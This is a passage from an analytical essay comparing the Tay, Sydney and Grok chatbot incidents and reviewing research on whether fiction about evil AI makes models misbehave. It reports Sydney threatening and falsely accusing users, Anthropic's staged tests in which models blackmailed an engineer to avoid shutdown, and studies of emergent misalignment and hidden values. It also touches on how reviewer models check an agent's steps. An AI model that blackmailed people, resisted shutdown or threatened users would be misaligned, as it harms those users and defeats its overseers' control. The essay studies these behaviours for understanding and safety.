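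The best argument for taking Tay seriously came from a reader who accepted that it was nothing like a superintelligence. This reader wrote that Tay was still informative because "the developers, researchers, promoters, and funders" of such systems are comparable to the people who would build the dangerous kind. Another reader hoped that companies would put more effort into making advanced AI safe than into a Twitter bot. The first reader agreed and suggested that Tay might serve as a cautionary example. Someone later replied that this clearly hadn't happened.

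Commenters also disagreed about how much Microsoft could have known. One was sure that the engineers had foreseen what happened, which would mean that managers either weren't told or didn't listen, but offered no evidence. Another thought it hard to predict what 4chan would do to a bot. Others answered that the company could have asked an internal team to attack the bot. Their argument is stronger, because testers could have found the problem by spending an afternoon being rude to the bot and trying its commands, without predicting 4chan's exact methods.

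The wolverine objection does not apply to the institutional argument, which compares one company with another rather than a chatbot with a superintelligence. The argument is that people in a hurry release systems they have not tested against hostile users, which could happen in both cases. If it is right, we should expect companies to repeat the mistake with stronger systems.

### Scherer on who is responsible

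If the lesson is about companies, it matters whether anyone holds them responsible. Scherer noticed that the press had focused on the people who talked to Tay rather than the people who designed it. This is only partly true of the headlines. Of five that O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* lists, only the *Washington Post*'s blames trolls. Several others describe Tay as if it turned racist by itself, but none of the five blames the designers outright.

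Scherer had some sympathy for designers. The rules of politeness depend on the situation, the culture and the period, so nobody could program them all in advance. Restricting what a system learns might keep out good things along with the bad, and asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would not have deterred trolls.

But he saw more serious problems with blaming the people who "teach" a system. After nearly 100,000 tweets, nobody may be able to tell where the system learned something. If a bad habit comes from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor liable. People may also teach a system something bad by accident, or without knowing that it is observing them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to guard against the "corruption" of their systems, and thought this duty would matter much more for educational tools and autonomous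 weapons than for chatbots.

He also expected such a duty to be hard to enforce, since developers can work out of sight, combine parts made elsewhere by others, and keep the inner workings secret. Tay supports his point about secrecy, because ten years later outsiders still cannot say how it worked.

Scherer assumed that Tay had learned from its users, which remains unproven. His conclusion is stronger without that assumption, because if the racism came from text that Microsoft had collected, users did not teach Tay to be racist and do not share the blame.

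### Sydney's threats and declarations of love

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which was meant to help people search the web, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Marvin von Hagen had published the bot's confidential rules on Twitter. The bot called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When another user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the bot insisted that the year was 2022 and said, "You have not been a good user." *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collects many such exchanges.

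Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien had a long conversation with the bot, which became more hostile as he asked it to explain itself. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. O'Brien said in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) that he found the experience deeply unsettling, even though he knew the bot could not think or feel.

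*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes the most famous conversation. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to Bing for two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and it replied that such a self would want to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour, it told him that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him, and it insisted that he did not love his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to asking for his love.

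### What caused it

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave two explanations. The model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it. The second explanation accounts for part of Roose's transcript, because he had asked about dark desires and told the bot to be as unfiltered as possible. Mowshowitz thought the bot had answered that question very well. But the declarations of love continued for much of an hour while Roose tried to change the subject. Roose's questions can't be the whole explanation, because many other users had received similar messages, according to a commentary in the AI Incident Database.

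In comments under the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suspected that Sydney's behavior came from how Microsoft had trained the model. ChatGPT, released ten weeks earlier, had been trained on human ratings, which made it polite. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped this step and hurriedly tuned a stronger OpenAI model on sample dialogues. Gwern later reported confirmation that Sydney was GPT-4 without the training on ratings.

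Web search made matters worse because Bing could find what people had written about it, including von Hagen's tweets, and add it to a conversation. This fits the popular story about Tay better than anything Tay is known to have done. Gwern, who thought that story was almost entirely a media invention, made the same contrast.

Someone else in the discussion believed that Microsoft had deliberately trained Sydney to be a little aggressive towards people who tried to trick it into breaking its rules. Gwern objected that nobody outside the company knew how it had trained the bot. If Microsoft did train Sydney this way, Sydney may have learned to treat anyone who corrected it as an attacker. That would be misalignment in the strict sense, because Microsoft would have intended the aggression only for people trying to trick it.

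The best evidence that Sydney pursued a goal is that it returned to romance after Roose changed the subject to rakes, and tried several arguments, including that his Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. But a language model continues the text in front of it, and after an hour of romance the most likely continuation is more romance, so this behavior is weaker evidence of a goal than it would be in a person. Any aim Sydney had seems to have lasted only as long as the conversation.

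Similar caution applies to the threats. If a stranger says he is thinking about ways to kill someone, the police take him seriously because few harmless people say that. Language models write such sentences whenever a user wants a thriller, so a threat from a model is much weaker evidence of a plan. It is still some evidence, because nobody could look inside the model and rule a plan out.

### A test of the institutional lesson

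The evidence of negligence is more straightforward. Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* describes a complaint about a rude new Bing chatbot that a user in India posted on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022. The chatbot had told the user that it was "perfect and superior" and did not need feedback. Twelve weeks later, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be so, but the user had already discovered it and reported it to Microsoft.

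Mikhail Parakhin of the Bing team wrote that Sydney had run in several countries for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The forum complaint contradicts this. A *Wall Street Journal* article that Gwern quoted reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to use its technology without training it more.

Microsoft and OpenAI had used a *red team*, a group of people who attack a system to find its faults, and Microsoft had built a filter for dangerous content. When Bing told Roose that its shadow self might engineer a virus or steal nuclear codes, the filter appeared to delete the message. Parakhin said the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible AI, and had been surprised by this angle of attack. Microsoft seems to have prepared for something like another Tay but met a different problem.

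All this gives limited support to the commenter who thought Tay was a lesson about companies. Two launches by one company are a small sample, and people discuss them because they went badly. Researchers can also learn little from them about training on human ratings, the method Microsoft skipped. One reader of Gwern's comments found that somewhat reassuring, because it meant Sydney was not evidence that the method fails in larger models.

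Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. After five, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. The limit ended conversations before Sydney was likely to appear, but it did not change the model. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous of Microsoft to present the failures as just a matter of tone.

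### Grok and three lines of instructions

Grok answers people publicly on X, so its failure looked much more like Tay's. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It also insulted Polish politicians and Turkey's president, and Turkey blocked some of its content, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). xAI deleted some of the posts and temporarily took the bot offline.

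xAI's explanation was far more specific than anything Microsoft has published about Tay. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and had lasted 16 hours, which is about as long as Tay's first run.

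The instructions were in Grok's *system prompt*, text that a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. xAI searched for the ones responsible using experiments that included *ablations*, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's conclusion that three passages were responsible. In the first, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply like a human, be engaging, and avoid repeating what the post already said.

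Each of these instructions might have been an ordinary commercial request on its own. xAI said that in combination they made Grok set aside its core values to engage the user, and reinforce any leanings the user had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. Microsoft had described Sydney's mirroring of a user's tone as an unwanted side effect, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to do it.

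A model can be misaligned even when it follows its instructions, as Grok did. Those instructions left out most of what xAI cared about, just as Mickey's orders to the broom did in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broom did not know that Mickey would mind a flood, but a modern language model can easily tell that a company does not want its product to praise Hitler. A better-aligned model would have understood that an instruction to match the tone of a post did not extend that far. Grok is a better example of misalignment than Tay because it had the knowledge Tay lacked and did not act on it.

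xAI's claim that the fault had nothing to do with the language model is therefore too generous to the model. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. Another model might have followed the same lines and been merely rude, and researchers could check by trying them on several. xAI had a commercial reason to blame a few sentences that it could delete and not the model that it was selling.

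Scherer's question is easier to answer for Grok than for Tay. Extremist users wrote the posts that Grok matched, but xAI had told it to match them and had restored the outdated instructions without noticing.

### The three cases compared

| | Tay (2016) | Sydney (2023) | Grok (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the bad behaviour | The echo command and probably badly filtered text | Probably too little training on human ratings, made worse by long chats and web searches | Outdated instructions, given to a model that could produce hate speech |
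| Role of users | Dictated many of the worst posts | Some provoked it, but others asked ordinary questions | Wrote extremist posts that it matched |
| Role of the maker's instructions | Unknown | It had confidential rules, and threatened a user who published them | The direct cause, according to xAI |
| Whether it pursued anything | No sign of it | Possibly, within a single conversation | No sign of it, beyond engaging the user |
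| Harm done | Public abuse, some of it aimed at named people | Distressed users and a false accusation of murder | Public hate speech |
| How it was stopped | Microsoft switched it off | Microsoft limited the length of conversations | xAI took it offline and removed the instructions |

Negligence is the only description that fits Tay, Sydney and Grok well. Sydney is the strongest candidate for misalignment in the strict sense, but the case depends on facts about its training that Microsoft has not released. All three count as misaligned in the loose sense, which covers any behaviour the maker did not want, but that sense also includes ordinary product faults, such as a satnav giving bad directions.

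### When a chatbot can do more than talk

Roose reassured his readers that Bing could not carry out any of its destructive ideas, writing, "It can only talk about them." Many newer systems can also act, using *tools*, meaning programs that a model can operate, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The model writes a step in words, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next step.

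A chatbot that only talks can't do much physical or financial damage unless a person acts on its words, but an agent with tools can. The argument about Sydney's intentions is therefore much less important for agents. If a system like Sydney threatened to expose a reporter as a murderer and then emailed his editor, the editor would get the same email whatever caused the threat.

Developers can also intervene when an agent uses tools. They can deny it access to the payment system, or have a second model read each planned step before the software carries it out. This review costs money, and it works only if the dangerous part of the plan appears in what the second model reads.

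Tay's shutdown is a poor guide to systems of this kind because almost everything about Tay made it easy to stop. Microsoft controlled the bot, which posted from one account, and could delete its posts. Thousands of people saw its failures as soon as they appeared. No businesses relied on it, and it had no goal that a shutdown would interfere with. Even so, Microsoft took up to 16 hours to act, and a week later it switched the bot back on by mistake.

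An agent working inside a company might have none of these advantages. Nobody on social media can see it copy a customer database or alter the accounts. Switching it off prevents further actions, but doesn't recover a leaked file or reverse a payment. A group of agents acting at Tay's rate of about 100 posts a minute would take about 6,000 actions in an hour.

A company can easily take several hours to stop a bot's bad behaviour after noticing it, even when every mistake is public. xAI noticed Grok's bad posts on the morning of 8 July. The update had begun at 11 p.m. the night before and lasted 16 hours, so if all of xAI's times are Pacific, it ran until about 3 p.m. that day.

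The remedies for Sydney and Grok do not transfer well either. A limit of five exchanges suited a search engine, but an agent that spends hours writing software cannot start over every five steps. Deleting instructions works only when the instructions caused the problem. If a system has an aim that lasts from one task to the next, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist being switched off, a possibility that the three chatbot incidents did not test.

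People may still find three successful shutdowns comforting. In *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant hoped Sydney would teach people that an AI could manipulate them long before it had a robot army. Another imagined people saying instead, "They shut that down, nothing to worry about."

Gwern came to believe that incidents like Sydney will never settle the matter. Many sceptics say they will worry about AI after a *warning shot*, an alarming event that does little damage. But they can always call such an event a minor bug because it does little damage, and an event that does great damage is no longer a warning. This argument goes a bit too far. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which came up in the discussion, killed nobody but caused an enormous backlash, while worse accidents elsewhere drew little response. So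 a nearly harmless event can change minds, but how dangerous an event was does not reliably predict whether it will.

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a stricter definition, in which a warning shot is an event that would have been lethal if the shot had not missed. Tay and Sydney do not meet it, because they could hurt people only with words. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer, because the models were acting on another company's computers.

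## Whether stories about evil machines make AI systems worse

People have written many reviews, plot summaries and fan pages about *Age of Ultron*, and developers train language models on this kind of text. The film might therefore influence real AI systems even if its plot is worthless as a forecast. Researchers use the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* for the general worry that models learn how AIs behave from writing about AIs that turn on their makers, and that some models then behave that way. Merity's account of Tay is a crude version of this idea, in which Microsoft fed the bot badly filtered text before launch and got the same sort of text back.

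### How a story could turn into behaviour

During pretraining, a model might have to continue a story in which an engineer has just decided to switch off the ship's computer. If it has already processed a lot of science fiction, it will predict that the computer locks the door. At this stage it has only learned how such stories usually go, much as it has learned that the detective usually finds the murderer.

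Training data for AI models includes many stories. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic* of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model. About a third were fiction, though the count doesn't show how many of those involved AI.

According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), post-training then elicits one persona from the many the model has learned. But developers can train for only some of the situations the assistant will face. If a situation looks like the opening of a thriller and post-training contained nothing similar, the model may fall back on what AI characters usually do in thrillers. If it has an email account, it could send real emails as part of that behavior.

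Any of these steps could fail. A model might keep fictional computers separate from the assistant it plays, as most readers distinguish Ultron from real software. Post-training might also affect a model's behavior in more situations than its designers expect. And a model could resist shutdown without having learned to from fiction, because almost any goal would give it a reason to resist, according to the argument from instrumental convergence.

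### The blackmail tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety report described a fictional test in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*). A month later, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios.

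The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. The model monitors email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody tells it to use the affair, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

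The researchers designed this situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these rates don't measure how often an assistant would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But they show that post-training had not ruled out blackmail.

The models' written reasoning is also less like Ultron's than the headlines might suggest. In one transcript, the model writes that it has been told to serve American interests, that decommissioning "would permanently end that capability", and that blackmail is ethically grey. It expresses no hatred of Kyle. This reasoning fits the instrumental argument at least as well as it fits a film plot.

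### What Anthropic changed

A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported how Anthropic had tried to remove the behaviour. Several of the experiments used stories.

Researchers had a model write fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories targeted the blackmail test or the other staged tests. The researchers trained a base model, one that had only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this fiction, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories.

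A much larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. Some of the stories showed what the researchers call good mental health. Their characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator described what was going on in their minds. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

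Kutasov and colleagues also varied the AI's name in a test where it could sabotage a rival's cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still did so quite often under its own name. They take this as a sign that the model had partly stopped playing the character it learned in safety training and was treating the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story.

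### What the experiments showed about the cause

Kutasov and colleagues first considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded behaviour like the blackmail, whether it had spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities, or whether safety training had a gap. They now mainly blame the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chat without tools, whereas the blackmail test gave the model an email account and left it to act. When they added tool descriptions to the chat exercises, the models improved faster on the staged tests, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Misbehaviour also fell during further training, which is evidence against training being the cause.

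A gap explains why the model fell back on something, but not what it fell back on. The researchers are more tentative about the second question, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail.

The success of the good stories can't replace that experiment, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Another of Anthropic's remedies contained no stories about AI, only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three staged tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent. If stories and advice both work, the success of the stories is weak evidence that other stories caused the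 misbehaviour.

The name test has the same limitation. It suggests that the effects of safety training had become tied to the name Claude, but it doesn't show where the behaviour under other names came from. The model could have learned it from thrillers about human blackmailers or from research papers about AIs that resist shutdown.

One earlier result fits poorly with the idea that the model thought it was in a story. Lynch and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by whether the model had written that the situation was real or that it was a test. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs it called real and in under 7 percent of those it called a test. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model can continue a dramatic story without saying that it is one.

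The coverage left out much of this. The Next Web said that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) included the words "most likely" in the article but not in the headline. Anthropic shares the blame, since it also published a social media thread and a blog post for the public alongside the technical post. Ars Technica quotes the company as pointing to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Readers who saw only that quote would not have learned that Anthropic's own safety training had left a gap.

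### Pretraining with more or less text about bad AI

A better test of the hypothesis is to pretrain several models that differ only in what they learn about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are small by current standards, but each run still took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time.

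One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out. The rest were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose either badly or well. The researchers gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

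The table gives the share of bad choices. The researchers had generated no documents on the material covered by the held-out questions. The last column gives results on the original questions after post-training, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Original questions | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
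| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

This is the best evidence that the hypothesis is at least partly true. What a model learns about AIs changes which option it picks for an AI, and the effect can persist after post-training.

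But guessing would score 50 percent, so the ordinary model, at 45 percent, could barely tell the options apart. The extra bad examples in the third row only moved the model from near-guessing to guessing, and they made no difference on the held-out questions. More surprisingly, the model trained on them came out of post-training better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The clearly harmful results come from adding bad examples late, and a film review from 2015 usually isn't added then.

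The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The synthetic documents included research papers, news stories and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction and film plots. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including both serious reporting on AI and fiction about machines like HAL 9000. So the harm might come from AI safety researchers' descriptions of what they fear rather than from fiction.

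*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a toy experiment that used artificial data containing no stories. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data showed an undesirable variant of each task, then trained the model on a narrow set of bad examples. The earlier exposure had little effect on how far the bad behaviour spread for easy tasks, but for a hard task the measure of spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. If real models work like this, the effect of bad text may depend heavily on what the model is later asked to do.

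### A model that talked like a villain

Researchers have also made a well-behaved model sound like Ultron without using any stories. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The retrained model said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice.

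*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the researchers had framed as educational. The educational code was just as insecure, so the model must have responded to something about the assistant who wrote it.

The result has held up. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and got misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time. Training on good advice in the same fields almost never produced such answers.

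A popular explanation is that the training examples are evidence about which character the model should play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts at 99 percent for a helpful assistant and 1 percent for a saboteur, and that the saboteur is ten times as likely as the assistant to slip a security hole into code without mentioning it. One such example raises the odds of the saboteur from 1:99 to 10:99. A second makes the odds about even, and a third brings the saboteur's probability to 91 percent. When a user has asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the odds don't change. This calculation isn't literally what happens in training, but it does account for the controls.

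Some evidence for this account comes from activity inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found several patterns of activity that the training had strengthened and that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening a "toxic persona" pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Training on a small amount of harmless data could also reverse the change. Vetter and colleagues did similar experiments on other models. When they strengthened one pattern in a Google model, its output included the dream of "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

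Vetter and colleagues then looked for the source of these patterns. They searched a million web documents for the text that activated the patterns most strongly, and found stories about dark villains, accounts of domination and abuse, sarcastic opinion pieces, and fan pages about fictional characters. Ultron has many such fan pages. The results suggest that this kind of text may be a source of the patterns, but they show only that it activates them. The documents also came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data.

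When the researchers trained models on the human-written documents themselves, the highest rate of misaligned answers was under 5 percent, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When they had another model turn the same material into questions and answers and trained on those, the rate reached 10 percent, with far fewer incoherent answers. Text about villains may teach a model the character without making the assistant act like it, and question-and-answer training may then connect the two. The results fit that hypothesis, but they could also mean only that models learn more easily from tidy examples.

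Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the evil-persona explanation. They measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The trained model's answers tended to be less evil as distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. The first result is a real problem for the simplest version of the persona account, because a new persona should show up everywhere. It is less of a problem if some questions bring out the persona more than others. Distance also doesn't explain why the answers sound like a tyrant rather than a careless programmer.

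*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested the role of learned associations more directly. A model that had learned to cheat on its tasks became misaligned in other ways too. Standard alignment training made it behave in chat but not when it was acting as an agent. The researchers then used documents written like pretraining text to break the link between this kind of cheating and bad character, and the wider misalignment disappeared. So the associations between traits that models learn from text do affect how they turn out, though people associated cheating with wickedness long before they wrote about robots.

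### Characters that resemble the assistant

If models learn from characters, it matters which ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026), by Jorio Cocola and colleagues, reports experiments with short stories in which every character is human. In 100 of the 6,000 stories in one set, a helpful person gives good advice until somebody insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

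The researchers then gave the characters different quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The trained assistant, which was more like the helpful characters, brought up bees about 50 percent of the time and crows about 10 percent. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

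If the same is true of ordinary pretraining, Ultron may be a fairly harmless influence, because he sneers at people, unlike AI assistants. HAL 9000 would be worse, since he is courteous and competent until the crew plan to disconnect him, which is close to the pattern in the experiment. A story about a polite human adviser who betrays a client might be just as bad, and no one looking for stories about evil machines would think to remove it.

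Research on real training data gives this some support. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which documents most influenced a model's response expressing a wish not to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in the desert.

However, these were small, concentrated sets of very artificial stories. When the researchers mixed them with text more like normal pretraining data, the effect on a base model was much weaker.

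### Leaving the bad stories out

The obvious remedy is to filter stories about hostile AI out of the training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering out nearly all discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points when measured before post-training and by 6 points when measured after it. The filtering barely reduced ability, with the average score on seven standard tests falling from 49 to 48 percent.

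One objection is that filtering makes the model ignorant more than it makes it good. Its training data contained very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so it could not learn much about what to do in one. Its answers on personality tests moved closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave. It might also be a poor assistant for AI safety researchers.

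A model trained without these stories may still find them later. Sydney found articles about itself by searching the web, and an agent with a browser could look up the plot of *Age of Ultron*. Filtering out stories about AI also leaves in all the stories about human villains. Filtering looks more useful for particular documents, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which Tice and colleagues mention as something a model could exploit.

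### Adding good examples

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, both before and after post-training. Adding them also leaves the model's knowledge of the world intact, though the models' scores on the standard tests fell by 2 to 4 points on average.

It is unclear whether the examples should be stories. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. The fiction did much worse than their documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They suggest that most of a novel is scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply a story about a loyal companion on a raft to a question about shutdown. Their successful documents also closely resembled the test questions, which makes the 9 percent look better than it should. Anthropic's stories did help, but Anthropic used more capable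 models and wrote its stories to fit a detailed account of how Claude should behave.

The more serious objection is that the benefit may be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that said how to choose fairly, then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the cases themselves favoured neither fairness nor low cost. When the fair choice was later no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice cases changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

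In conversation, both versions still explained the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. Another model, which the researchers trained by rewarding its choices, sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning but still picked the cheap crew.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through further training. OpenAI's researchers, whose work Baines and colleagues cite, found in March 2026 that such effects tend to disappear once a model is trained to reason. The type of further training may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's exercises rewarded harmless behaviour, so they pushed in the same direction as the documents. In the shipping experiments, later training either pushed the other way or was neutral. Commercial training probably includes some of each,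 because developers also reward models for finishing tasks, and a flawed task can reward cheating.

Baines and colleagues tested few kinds of model, mostly ran each experiment once, and do not claim to have matched the methods of the leading companies. But their result is a good reason to treat uplifting stories as a supplement to careful post-training, which is also how Anthropic describes its own stories. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

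### Writing less about rogue AI

Asking writers to stop producing stories about evil machines, as some people suggest, is the weakest remedy, because the old stories would still exist and developers would keep training AI systems on them.

An individual writer also has very little influence. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples throughout pretraining, equivalent to some 38,000 novels about misbehaving AIs at roughly 130,000 tokens each. These examples raised the rate of bad choices by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Examples added late had larger effects with about a tenth as much text, but the developer decides what a model is trained on last.

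If people stopped writing about AI misbehaviour, useful training material might even be lost. Many of the documents that made models better describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and then decides against it, and writers cannot show that decision without saying what the AI might have done. Researchers who describe dangerous behaviour in detail have a stronger reason for caution than novelists, because a model could learn from their papers how its overseers try to catch it. They could publish such details in a form that developers can easily recognise and leave out of training, and the public could still read them.

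## What these comparisons do to public understanding

Stories about hostile machines reach people as well as language models, and critics have long complained about their effect. Some say films make people fear the wrong thing. *Apocalypse Delayed*, an essay on *Terminator 2*, quotes Yisong Yue of the California Institute of Technology, who accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but says it "will not be anything like what's in these movies." James Barrat complained that Hollywood makes people take the danger too lightly.

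Other critics think that talk of extinction, whether or not it comes from a film, distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors of *Nature*, quotes their 2023 demand that people stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said, more mildly, that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't show that it is the greatest risk.

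These complaints partly conflict. A film can hardly terrify people about AI and also convince them there is nothing to worry about, though it might do each to a different audience. The complaints are also all claims about cause and effect, but most of the evidence comes from surveys, which record what people think without showing why.

### What people said in 2019

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports on an online survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI were shown eight short statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. In the table, "concerned" and "excited" refer to the people at either end of a ten-point scale, and "likely" is the share who rated the statement's likelihood of coming true at 8 or more out of 10.

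| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Cater to us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
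| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The statement about more powerful computers is the closest to Ultron, and Cave and colleagues call it "Uprising". But it mentions no robots or attack, and many AI researchers would agree with it. Somebody who had never seen a science-fiction film could reasonably find it worrying, so the 45 percent of these people who were worried by it may not have got their fear from films.

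When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. Six of those named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the term they had been asked to describe. Two named *The Terminator*, and nobody named Ultron. People may still have absorbed an idea from a film without remembering which one.

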